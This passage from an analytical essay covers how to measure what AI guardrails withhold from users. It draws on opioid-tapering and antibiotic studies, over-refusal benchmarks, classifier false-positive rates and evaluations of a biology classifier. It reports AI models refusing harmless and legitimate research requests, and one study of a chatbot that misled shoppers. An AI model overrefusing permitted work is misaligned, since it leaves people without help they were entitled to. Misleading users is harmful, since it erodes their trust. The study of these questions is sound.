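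Removing the pain scores from the payment formula was a reasonable precaution, but the agency could have kept the questions in the survey for information. Instead it dropped them in the same years that hospitals were cutting opioid prescriptions, when pain was the thing the new limits were most likely to make worse. A man who spent two nights in agony after a knee operation could still give his hospital a low overall mark, but the national survey no longer had a question about his pain. A hospital could then report steady scores partly because pain was no longer measured.

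### Lower doses for people who already depended on opioids

Unlike someone recovering from a hernia repair, patients who have taken opioids every day for years have physically adapted to the drug, and a lower dose can bring withdrawal, a return of pain, or both. When American doctors came under pressure to reduce these doses, some researchers again used patient satisfaction to judge how much harm the reductions did.

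Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfaction With Care After Reducing Opioids for Chronic Pain*, studied 2,492 medical visits by members of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. Each patient had been taking at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for at least six months. After 29% of the visits, the dose fell below that level for at least 30 days. The researchers counted a survey score of at least nine out of ten as favourable.

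| Visits | Favourable, dose reduced | Favourable, dose not reduced | Odds of an unfavourable score after a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.4% | 89.9% | +31% (0% to +73%) |
| With the patient's assigned doctor | 90.8% | 89.5% | +16% (−21% to +70%) |
| With another doctor | 82.8% | 88.0% | +50% (+1% to +123%) |

The last column is adjusted for differences between the patients and between the doctors. Sharp and colleagues concluded that reducing opioids is "not associated with lower patient satisfaction scores", and that this should reassure doctors. But their best estimate is that a reduction raised the odds of an unfavourable score by almost a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (a *p*-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05). Setting the cut-off at nine also hid some of the possible loss in satisfaction, because a patient whose score fell from eight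 to one would have counted as unfavourable both times.

Only about 18% of patients returned the survey. Sharp and colleagues argue that patients who were angry about losing their opioids would have been the most eager to respond, so the survey should have overstated any drop in satisfaction. That may be true of angry patients, but it is less likely to be true of those who were in withdrawal, had become depressed or had stopped seeing their doctor. In its prescribing guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2022) notes research linking dose reductions to later termination of care.

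The study's purpose makes some of these weaknesses easier to excuse. Sharp and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether doctors who followed the guidelines would get worse reviews, and the scores doctors receive are the right data for that question. They also argued that it would be unreasonable to keep 20 patients on risky doses in the hope of avoiding one bad rating. This argument is sound if the lower dose is safer, but it relies on the restriction having benefits, and the survey could not show whether it did.

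Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied the outcomes of tapering using insurance records for 113,618 people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a year. They counted a patient as tapering if the average dose fell by at least 15% during a 60-day window (UC Davis Health, *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose*, 2021). Tapering patients had 9.3 emergency visits or admissions for overdose or withdrawal per 100 person-years (one person-year is one patient followed for a year), against 5.5 among patients who kept their dose, according to AAFP's *What are the risks of tapering chronic opioids?* Mental health crises were also more common among tapering patients. Agnoli and colleagues put the absolute differences at about three to four events per 100 person-years (quoted in Psychiatric News, 2021).

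A difference of 3.8 events per 100 person-years is large for the people concerned but would barely show in a survey. Among 1,000 tapering patients, it means about three extra emergencies in a month. At an 18% response rate, fewer than one of those three patients would answer on average. Even if all three answered and each lowered their rating from ten to one, the average across the 1,000 patients would fall by only 0.03 points. A patient may also fill in a survey about a single visit days after the doctor lowers the dose and months before a crisis.

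### Did the lower doses cause the harm?

Doctors may taper a patient's opioids because the patient has started drinking or running out of pills early, and such a patient was already at higher risk. To account for this, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, compared the rates of overdose and mental health crisis in 19,377 patients before and after tapering. They left out the first 12 months after each taper began, expecting the early dangers to pass and the rates to end up lower than before, but the rates were higher.

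| Emergency visits or admissions per 100 person-years | Before the taper | 12 to 24 months after it began | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 3.5 | 5.4 | +57% |
| Overdose alone | 2.0 | 2.8 | +40% |
| Mental health crisis | 3.0 | 4.4 | +52% |

Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything fixed, such as sex or a long history of depression, but not of things that change. If a woman loses her job, starts taking extra pills and has her dose cut as a result, the job loss may explain both the taper and a later overdose.

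One result makes it harder to explain the overdoses by lower doses alone. Patients who had stopped opioids completely by the end of the first year had, if anything, slightly fewer overdoses than before, although the estimate is uncertain. Those who were back near their original dose had almost twice as many as before. Perhaps lowering a dose and then raising it again is especially dangerous because people lose their tolerance. Or perhaps the patients with the least stable lives were both the least able to complete a taper and the most likely to overdose.

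Other studies are also mixed. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, with 199,836 patients, links tapering to a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide. The CDC guideline cites one study in which stopping for at least three months was associated with about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, an early taper was associated with a lower risk of overdose among people who had only recently reached a high long-term dose. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that tapering harmed some long-term patients, but it doesn't establish how large the harm was or who is at risk.

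Even a direct question about pain might not have found them. The American Pain Society's *Pain Care Outcomes Unaffected by Opioid Dose Reductions* reports that chronic pain patients at centres with dose-reduction policies had about the same pain, enjoyment of life and depressive symptoms as patients elsewhere. This is good news about the typical patient, but it doesn't rule out a few extra overdoses per hundred patients, which an average pain score would also hide.

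A more specific satisfaction question would at least have come closer to detecting harm. *Factors Associated with Pain Treatment Satisfaction* (2021) reports on people with chronic pain who rated their pain treatment instead of a visit to the doctor. Of these, 39% had low satisfaction, and people who had come off opioids in the past year tended to be less satisfied. These patients differed from Kaiser's, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a patient could think that her doctor was polite and attentive on the day he lowered her dose, and also think that her pain treatment had become much worse.

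### Delayed antibiotics

Antibiotics do little for most coughs and colds, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Many doctors therefore use delayed prescribing. They give the patient a prescription, or leave it at the desk for her to collect, and advise her to use it only if she hasn't improved after a few days. This restriction is mild because the patient knows what the doctor is holding back and can usually get it.

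Spurling, Del Mar and colleagues (2017) reviewed 11 trials of delayed prescribing, with 3,555 patients, for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Some trials compared delayed prescriptions with immediate ones, and some compared them with no prescription.

| Comparison | Used antibiotics | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate or delayed | 93% or 31% | 91% or 86% |
| Delayed or none | 28% or 14% | 87% or 82% |

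Delaying prescriptions cut antibiotic use by two-thirds. Satisfaction fell by five points, which the reviewers found was not statistically significant. The fall could still be real, and a small one would make sense, because immediate antibiotics modestly relieved the symptoms of ear infections and sore throats. The reviewers found no difference in many other outcomes. The satisfaction ratings and the symptom results are roughly consistent, and both suggest that most patients lose very little by waiting.

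The reviewers also found no difference in complications, but trials of this size are too small to reliably detect differences in rare ones. Gulliford and colleagues (2016) counted complications in the records of 610 British general practices, which covered 45.5 million person-years. They estimated that if an average practice with 7,000 patients cut the share of respiratory consultations ending in an antibiotic by 10%, it might see about one more case of pneumonia a year and about one more peritonsillar abscess (a collection of pus beside the tonsil) every ten years. Meningitis and several other serious complications were no more common at practices that prescribed less.

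No satisfaction survey could have detected that one extra case of pneumonia a year among 7,000 patients. The estimate is uncertain, since practices that prescribe less may differ in other ways, and a doctor who rarely prescribes antibiotics may be more inclined to record "pneumonia" when she does. But it gives a practice a definite figure to weigh. One more case a year, usually treatable, may well be worth accepting to avoid hundreds of unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

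The benefit of limiting antibiotics is as hard to find in a survey as the harm. The people who gain most from slower antibiotic resistance are future patients with serious infections, many of whom have never visited the practice. A woman with a sore throat who would have felt better a little sooner with antibiotics has a fair reason to give four stars instead of five, though the doctor may still have been right to make her wait.

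### When the ratings gave the right answer

After routine surgery, satisfaction surveys seem to have supported the correct conclusion, mainly because the restriction took away pills of little value. Patients would also have noticed within days any pain that the missing pills would have relieved, and they could telephone for more. A survey has a fair chance of detecting harm in those conditions, but these surveys were so small that most of the evidence came from refill counts and pain ratings.

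Long-term patients had come to depend on the medication their doctors were reducing. The harm could take months to appear, and it fell heavily on a few people while most others coped. Those few were also the least likely to return a questionnaire. Agnoli concluded in the UC Davis Health article that tapering patients need "significant support" to reduce their doses safely. A hospital that looked only at the share of favourable ratings, 86.4%, would have had no reason to provide that support.

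Satisfaction scores looked much the same in these two cases, so a company cannot use a satisfaction survey to work out which kind of case it is in. A person who occasionally asks a chatbot for help with a letter is like the surgical patient, and if a guardrail blocks her she can write it herself. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for a year is more like the patient on long-term opioids. Before it restricts anything, a company could learn a lot by finding out how many of its users are in that position.

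Researchers who study opioid reductions have begun to look for people the early surveys missed. *The evaluating prescription opioid changes in veterans (EPOCH) study* describes a postal and telephone survey that asked long-term patients how much pain interfered with their lives. Of the 14,160 veterans contacted, 65.4% completed it, and the researchers used medical records to check how the rest differed. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* sets out a plan to study patients no questionnaire can reach, those who died by suicide after their opioids were reduced, by interviewing their families and friends.

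## Measuring what a guardrail withholds

A company can also study the requests its guardrail blocked and the answers it withheld. Unlike survey results, the findings don't depend on who replies or on whether users noticed that anything was missing.

### How often the guardrail fires

The simplest measure is the firing rate, the share of requests on which the guardrail acts. A company can read this rate from its logs, or estimate it before launch with a shadow deployment, in which the guardrail labels real requests but blocks none. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's newer classifiers for weapons-related requests this way and found that they flagged 0.05% of traffic.

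The rate for the previous version was 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced that version in 2025, described the refusal rate as "not statistically significantly higher" than without the classifiers. So even when refusals are counted, a nonsignificant difference could mean thousands of extra refusals a day on a busy service.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is a false positive rate. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate on all traffic would give nearly the same upper limit on mistaken refusals. But neither rate shows what share of the blocked requests were mistakes. Suppose 500 of a million requests are blocked. If 450 of those were harmless, the false positive rate is about 0.045%, and if 50 were, it is about 0.005%. Both rates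 are small, but in the first case the rules allowed nine out of ten of the blocked requests.

To find out how often a guardrail blocks requests it should allow, reviewers have to read a random sample of blocked requests and apply the rules to each. If they read 400 and decide that the rules allow 320, then 80% of the blocks were mistakes, give or take four points. Only the company, or someone it gives access to its logs, can do this with real traffic.

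A guardrail's firing rate also falls when people give up on asking. If a nurse stops asking about drug doses after three fallback responses, the guardrail fires less often and appears to have improved. The rate also doesn't count partial compliance, because no classifier fires when the model leaves something out.

### Anthropic's August 2026 update

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at Fable 5's launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained it. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and passes the rest to Claude Opus 5.

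The 85% fall covers all biology fallbacks, which have different causes. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design on purpose, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. It acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A vaccine researcher stopped by the classifier loses help even though the block is intended and therefore not a false positive. The invented figures below show how far the number of false positives can differ from the amount of help lost.

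| Reason for the fallback | At launch | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request that the rules allow | 900 | 50 |
| Legitimate research that the rules block | 95 | 95 |
| Attempt to do harm | 5 | 5 |
| All fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 |

Fallbacks fall by 85% and false positives by 94%, while researchers lose exactly as much as before and now account for almost two-thirds of the remaining fallbacks. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist doing similar work today would probably be restricted too, and lowering the false positive rate would not help.

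It is also unclear which blocks count as false positives. As a precaution, Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests around the forbidden topics. In August, it called blocks inside this margin false positives. In September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block" and said it had deliberately widened the margin for cybersecurity. Under that definition, a company could argue that blocks inside the margin are intended and leave them out of its count. Publishing separate counts for the margin, research blocked on purpose and plain mistakes would be clearer.

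Even separate counts would give every fallback the same weight. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had harmless requests blocked and that some sessions stopped mid-task. A student who gets a good answer from the weaker model loses almost nothing, but someone whose overnight analysis stops partway through may lose a day.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

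Outsiders who can't see the logs can write their own harmless requests and count the refusals. XSTest, the first test designed for this, had 250 handwritten prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) added pictures to XSTest and found that guardrails that check only the request greatly increase refusals of harmless ones. Many of those guardrails also block requests that the model would have answered safely, so the user loses an answer with no gain in safety.

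*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test for biology. It has 47 sets of three protein-design tasks, worded nearly the same within each set but involving different proteins. One set asks for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. In May 2026, the researchers put each task to 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 requests with a plainly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for seven of the models.

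| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

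Companies have since released newer models, but the comparison between the two Claude versions is still useful. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use task, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that result. It did refuse harmless tasks more than twice as often, so users lost help. The last column is also essential because it shows that Mistral Large 3, which hardly ever refused a harmless task, hardly ever refused any task at all.

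Weidener and colleagues rank the models by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the refusal rate on dual-use tasks. Grok 4.20 comes first with 0.787, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 0.13. This score treats every dual-use refusal as a success, although the researchers gave those tasks a legitimate research purpose. Like the false positive rate, it therefore doesn't count those refusals as errors. If we replace the dual-use rate with the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests, Gemini gets 0.92 and Grok 0.97. A vaccine researcher might well prefer Gemini, which would help her far more often, but fifteen harmful requests are too few to settle which model is safer.

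The test also records partial compliance, which a count of refusals misses. Across all tasks, models refused 30.2% of the time and complied only partly another 15.8%. But Weidener and colleagues counted an answer as partial only if it hedged openly, and three other AI models labelled the answers. They could have labelled an answer as full compliance even if it left out a crucial step without saying so.

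Refusals do more harm when a model works through many steps on its own. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole process. If a model refuses 5% of harmless steps at random, a ten-step task has a 60% chance of finishing.

A model can also look accurate if the scoring leaves out its refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6% of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6%. The usual scoring drops these sequences from the results, so neither model would get a false positive for any of them.

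The choice of harmless requests can greatly affect the result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text guardrails on 100 harmful requests, 100 ordinary harmless ones and 100 harmless ones written to be hard. One guardrail's block rate for harmful requests was 87 percentage points higher than for ordinary harmless ones, but only 22 points higher than for the hard ones. It therefore blocked 65 more of the hard harmless requests than of the ordinary ones. The other guardrail blocked nine more.

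A guardrail's false positive rate on a test made up of hard requests can't be taken as its rate on real traffic. Suppose it blocks 65% of legitimate but hard requests and no ordinary ones, and one real request in 1,000 is hard. Its false positive rate is 65% on the test and 0.065% in use. The company can accurately report 0.065%, even though people who ask hard questions for a living can rightly complain that 65% of those questions are blocked.

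Tests can also miss the worst-affected subject. In June, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 in the policy areas it had tested, while the biology classifier was blocking nearly everything in biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous outsider, identified the problem with only 120 exam questions. It reports that Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The model also blocked nine of 15 in college chemistry, eight of 15 in college medicine and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

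The overall figure of 36% means little, since it depends on how many questions the author took from each subject. The author concludes that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology, but with only 15 questions each, that difference could be due to chance. The result for school biology is solid, because even allowing for the small sample, the true block rate was probably above 78%.

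### Comparing the two answers

To measure what a user loses when a guardrail withholds an answer, experts can compare that answer with the one the user received. Counting refusals is not enough, because it does not show whether the withheld answers were good. An AI model's answer may be wrong, as about half of GPT Base's solutions were in the maths study, and withholding a wrong answer may help the user.

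A company would take a random sample of affected requests and remove names and other private details. For each request, it would collect the answer the user got and generate the answer the same model gives with the guardrail off. It would remove notices and other clues to which answer is which, put the pair in random order and give it to two experts in the subject. They would first check each answer for errors and omissions, then judge whether it would have let the user do what they were trying to do. If asked for an overall preference first, the experts might reward length or charm, as ordinary users do.

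Here is an invented result for 200 requests that a guardrail passed to a weaker model.

| | Withheld answer adequate | Withheld answer inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Received answer adequate** | 125 | 5 |
| **Received answer inadequate** | 45 | 25 |

In a sample of 200 requests that the guardrail affected, users got an adequate answer 130 times and would have got one 170 times without it. The loss is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14 to 26. A sample of this size is enough because both answers respond to the same request, so differences between requests largely cancel out. If the guardrail affects 1% of all requests, users lose an adequate answer on about 0.2% of all requests.

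This method works especially well for partial compliance and invisible restrictions, where users' own ratings are least reliable. It works less well for open refusals because the experts will recognize them, though they can still judge whether the withheld answer was correct.

The company also has to choose which version of the model supplies the withheld answer. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would isolate the loss caused by the safeguards that Anthropic lifted for Mythos 5. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards. Comparing Fable 5 with one of those would measure the loss from all restrictions together, including refusals the model learned in training.

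Some people would reject both comparisons. thezvi argues that without the safeguards, Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 and everyone would have used Opus all the time, so the alternative to Fable 5 with 5% fallbacks was Opus, not an unrestricted model. By that comparison, a biology student whose question fell back to Opus 4.8 lost little or nothing. This is a good defence of releasing the model with a crude guardrail, but a weaker one of any particular block, since Anthropic removed most of the biology fallbacks within two months. Researchers should therefore state whether they are measuring the loss against no guardrail, a narrower guardrail or no product.

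Experts can judge only the answers, so they can't tell whether the user found the missing fact elsewhere in a minute or abandoned the project. For dangerous subjects, they also need clearance and a secure place to work, so only the company or an outside group it trusts with an unrestricted model could run the study.

### Comparing affected users at random

To learn what users do without the answer a guardrail withholds, a company has to compare people who encountered the guardrail with similar people who didn't. It can't compare blocked users with everyone else, because people who ask about toxins differ from people who ask for recipes. Advertisers have solved a similar problem. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) describes a platform that shows an advertisement to one random group and records when it would have shown it to the other.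 This record makes possible a triggered analysis, which compares people who saw the advertisement with people who would have seen it.

A company can do the same by running its classifier in both groups. In one group, flagged requests go to the weaker model. In the other, the classifier records its decision but doesn't act on it, so the user gets the full answer. The company then compares only the flagged users in each group. Shadow deployment already provides the second group.

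Without the silent record, the company could divide the difference between the whole groups by the share of users affected, but that magnifies the uncertainty by the same factor. With 10,000 users in each group, the average rating is accurate to within about 0.03 points. If the guardrail affects 1% of users, the estimated loss for each of them is accurate only to within about three points, on a scale where the best and worst ratings are four points apart.

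The comparison is fair only if the guardrail doesn't change who gets flagged. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states this condition formally and tests for violations before limiting the analysis to affected people. A guardrail can easily violate it. Suppose the classifier flags 100 users in each group, and each blocked user rephrases the question twice and is flagged both times. The blocked group then has 300 flagged requests and the other group has 100, although the same number of people are affected. If blocked users give up instead, the blocked group's count is too low.

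The company can fix this by following each user from their first flagged request, since both groups have had the same experience until then. It should also check that it has flagged about the same number of users in each group. If it has flagged 100 in one and 60 in the other, some people may have heard about the guardrail and decided not to ask.

### Why dangerous answers can't be part of the trial

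If a company measures what a guardrail withholds by switching it off for a random half of flagged users, that comparison group receives full answers to requests that the classifier flagged as dangerous. This may be acceptable for a guardrail on swearing, but not for one on biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of such weapons. A company running this experiment would expect to help two or three out of any five people like them.

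People could also exploit the trial by opening several accounts. If each account has a 50% chance of being exempt from the guardrail, someone who opens ten has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one exempt account. If the company exempts only 1% of accounts, the chance is still almost 10%.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, faced the same objections to a trial at Facebook, where leaving some users unmoderated would have exposed other people to violent threats. They instead used the fact that Facebook's classifier scores each comment and acts when the score passes a threshold. Comments just below the threshold are much like those just above it, but usually only those above it are hidden or deleted. From 412 million comments, the researchers compared those within five percentage points of the threshold. People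 whose comments Facebook deleted posted less at first and gradually returned to their old rate, but they continued to break the rules less often.

An AI company could compare requests in the same way. If its classifier blocks at a score of 0.80, a question that scores 0.79 gets the full answer and a very similar one that scores 0.81 doesn't. The study doesn't require giving anyone an answer that the classifier would have blocked. But the result applies only near the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge about their own result. The comparison would measure what a student with a slightly alarming question loses because of the safety margin, but not what a virologist loses if all her requests score 0.99.

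### Loosening a rule in stages

A company can run a randomized trial when it has already decided to relax a rule. Before the August update, for example, Anthropic could have given the new classifier to a random half of users two weeks early. Both classifiers would run in the background for everyone to identify the affected requests, which are those that the old one blocks and the new one allows. The trial would release only answers that the company had already judged safe, and the other half of users would wait two more weeks for them.

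The same approach could measure the harm that false positive rates leave out. Anthropic relaxes its life-science safeguards for professionals it has vetted. If a company approves more researchers than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare the work of those admitted in October with that of equally qualified people who wait until December. The difference would directly estimate how much the safeguards hinder researchers they were not meant to stop.

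A trial that loosens a guardrail in stages can still underestimate how much users lose to the guardrail. Like the students in Beijing, many users may not try what the new rule allows. Researchers who pass vetting may also have better alternatives than those who never apply, such as graduate students without a laboratory's backing. The trial also doesn't measure the loss from answers that stay forbidden for everyone.

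### The trouble with testing Claude Fable 5

Most of these measures rely on the company to examine its own guardrail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent organisations that tried to test Fable 5 in June 2026 often couldn't tell which model they were testing. Anthropic's coding app recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log instead of in the answer. Testers who connected to the model directly got a refusal, and had to choose between counting it as a failure and sending the question to Opus 4.8 themselves.

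The way refusals were scored made a great difference in some subjects and almost none overall. When the testing firm Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the firm counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 ranked 94th. Yet the firm's overall index, which dilutes such losses just as satisfaction scores do, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

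Neither GPQA score measures how much the guardrail reduced performance. The first includes another model's work, and the second assumes that a user who is refused gets no help. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8. The gap of about five points doesn't isolate the safeguards' effect, because the diverted tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder for any model. To measure that effect, the testers would have had to run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, which they couldn't get.

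The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions. Results from testers who did go ahead could become outdated, since Anthropic could retune the classifiers at any time without changing the model.

Several of these problems are easy to fix. A company can label each answer with the model that wrote it, number each version of its classifier, and announce changes. It can exempt accredited testers from data retention, or let them run secret questions on equipment that keeps no copy. It is harder for a company to provide an unrestricted model to compare with the restricted one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that scores from such a model would describe something the public can't use. That objection holds for a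 product review, but measuring what the restriction withholds requires both scores.

If the company won't hand over the unrestricted model, it could run the testers' questions on it and return only the scores. Testers would have to trust the company's marking, though they could check it by including questions on harmless subjects, where both versions should score the same. They would also need a sample of real affected requests, because exam questions don't measure what users lose. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test its models with and without their harmlessness training to assess how dangerous the models are. Testers could use the same kind of access to measure what the safeguards withhold from users.

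## Measuring what happens to users afterwards

Comparing the answer a guardrail withheld with the one the user received shows what the guardrail removed, but not what the user did next. A user given the full answer might still have misread it and done the wrong thing. Researchers have to track what happens to users afterwards to find out whether the guardrail left them worse off.

### Whether users reach the right decision

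The most direct method is to have someone other than the user judge whether she succeeded at her task. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical questions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right next step in each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose from the same options. Some had help from one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

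Participants chose the right step only 43% of the time, and having an AI model made no clear difference. On their own, the models chose correctly 56% of the time and named a relevant illness in 95% of cases, while the people using them named one in fewer than 35%. Some users didn't tell the model about important symptoms. Others read the name of the right illness in the conversation but didn't include it in their answer. Comparing a model's answers with and without a guardrail can therefore overstate the harm the guardrail does to users, because some of them would not have benefited from the better answer.

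Bean and colleagues had AI models play the patient, which might save a company money. The simulated patients chose correctly 57% of the time, and their scores did not reliably predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants read about invented symptoms, so they felt none of the fear or urgency of a real illness. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the facts they need. *More than Decision Support* (2026) studied real decisions through diaries in which patients were asked to include a transcript of the day's conversation with an AI model and to describe how it had affected their emotions and what part a doctor's advice had played. Such diaries provide information much closer to what a company needs, but few users would hand over so much private information, and those who would may be unusual.

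### What people can do without the tool

Some guardrails are meant to make people do more of the work themselves, like the maths tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. The way to test them is to take the tool away and see what people can do.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and another a week later. Students who could use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. Students who had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This last comparison is weak because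 only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, were in this group.

In this study, users' opinions were fairly accurate. Of the students with access, 88% called AI helpful, and on average they predicted its effect on their test scores about correctly, while students without access overestimated it. People who lose access to a tool because of a guardrail may also overestimate how much it helped them, although the students in this study without access had gone without AI for only an hour.

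Other trials disagree about whether using AI helps or hurts people after they lose access to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved more problems while they had AI, but after losing it they solved fewer and gave up more often than the comparison group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and people with less education kept a modest part of their gain, but its follow-up came immediately after the task. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how people use the tool, so a company has to test whether a guardrail against finished answers helps people learn.

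An unaided test is also relevant only if the user wanted to learn the skill. It would be a poor way to judge a guardrail on health questions, because people rarely ask about a rash to get better at diagnosing rashes.

### Asking again weeks later

People can judge an answer better once they have acted on it, so a company can repeat its survey after a few weeks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" About 95% of participants came back to answer, a far higher rate than most companies could expect from their own users.

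People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The gap was just as large in the group that had chatted about hobbies, so it does not show that the advice helped. Overall, people who had discussed a personal problem felt no better at the follow-up than the hobby group. Delayed ratings therefore need a comparison group as much as immediate ratings do.

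Luettgau and colleagues also tried something close to a guardrail by telling the model to be especially careful about safety in some of the conversations. This slightly reduced how many suggestions it made, but had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice, whether they thought it had helped or how they felt weeks later. That is mildly reassuring about cautious prompts, but the researchers did not test whether the cautious version was worse by no more than a set margin, and a separate filter removed harmful advice from every conversation.

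Measuring later can also show that a benefit was brief. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better straight after talking to a model that tried to build a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. This benefit shrank over the month, and their psychological health did not improve. If a company had restricted the relationship-building model and measured mood after each chat, it would have recorded a drop that was a poor guide to how people were doing a month later.

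A follow-up can also ask about regret, but the wording matters. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) asked people who had just finished a data task how much they regretted relying on the guidance they received, from 1 to 7. The median was 5 when the guidance came from an AI and 2 when it came from an expert, so the answers may partly reflect what people think of AI. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations for regret and counted it only if the user linked it to acting on the AI's guidance, so "I'm so stupid" was not enough. A company could ask, "Did you do anything because of this answer that you now wish you hadn't?" If it is evaluating a guardrail, it should also ask, "Did you put anything off because you didn't get an answer?", since a person who was refused has no advice to regret.

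### Showing people what they missed

Some users never discover what was missing, however long researchers wait, so researchers can instead tell them and ask for a second rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on feedback that an AI model, playing the buyer, gave right after a conversation, and another on feedback it gave after learning how the purchase turned out. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot.

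| Feedback used in training | Rating right after choosing | Rating after learning the truth | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two versions of the chatbot almost equally before they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but more than a point apart on a five-point scale afterwards. An ordinary satisfaction survey would have shown almost no difference between a chatbot that misled people and one that served them fairly well.

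A company could use Liang and colleagues' method to test a guardrail, although their study did not involve one and its participants were playing a role. The company could show a random sample of affected users the full answer a few days later and ask for their rating again. The gardener whose chatbot left out the waiting time for his greenhouse would then see the number. He would probably change his rating if he had guessed and gone in early, but he might not if he had already read the number on the packet.

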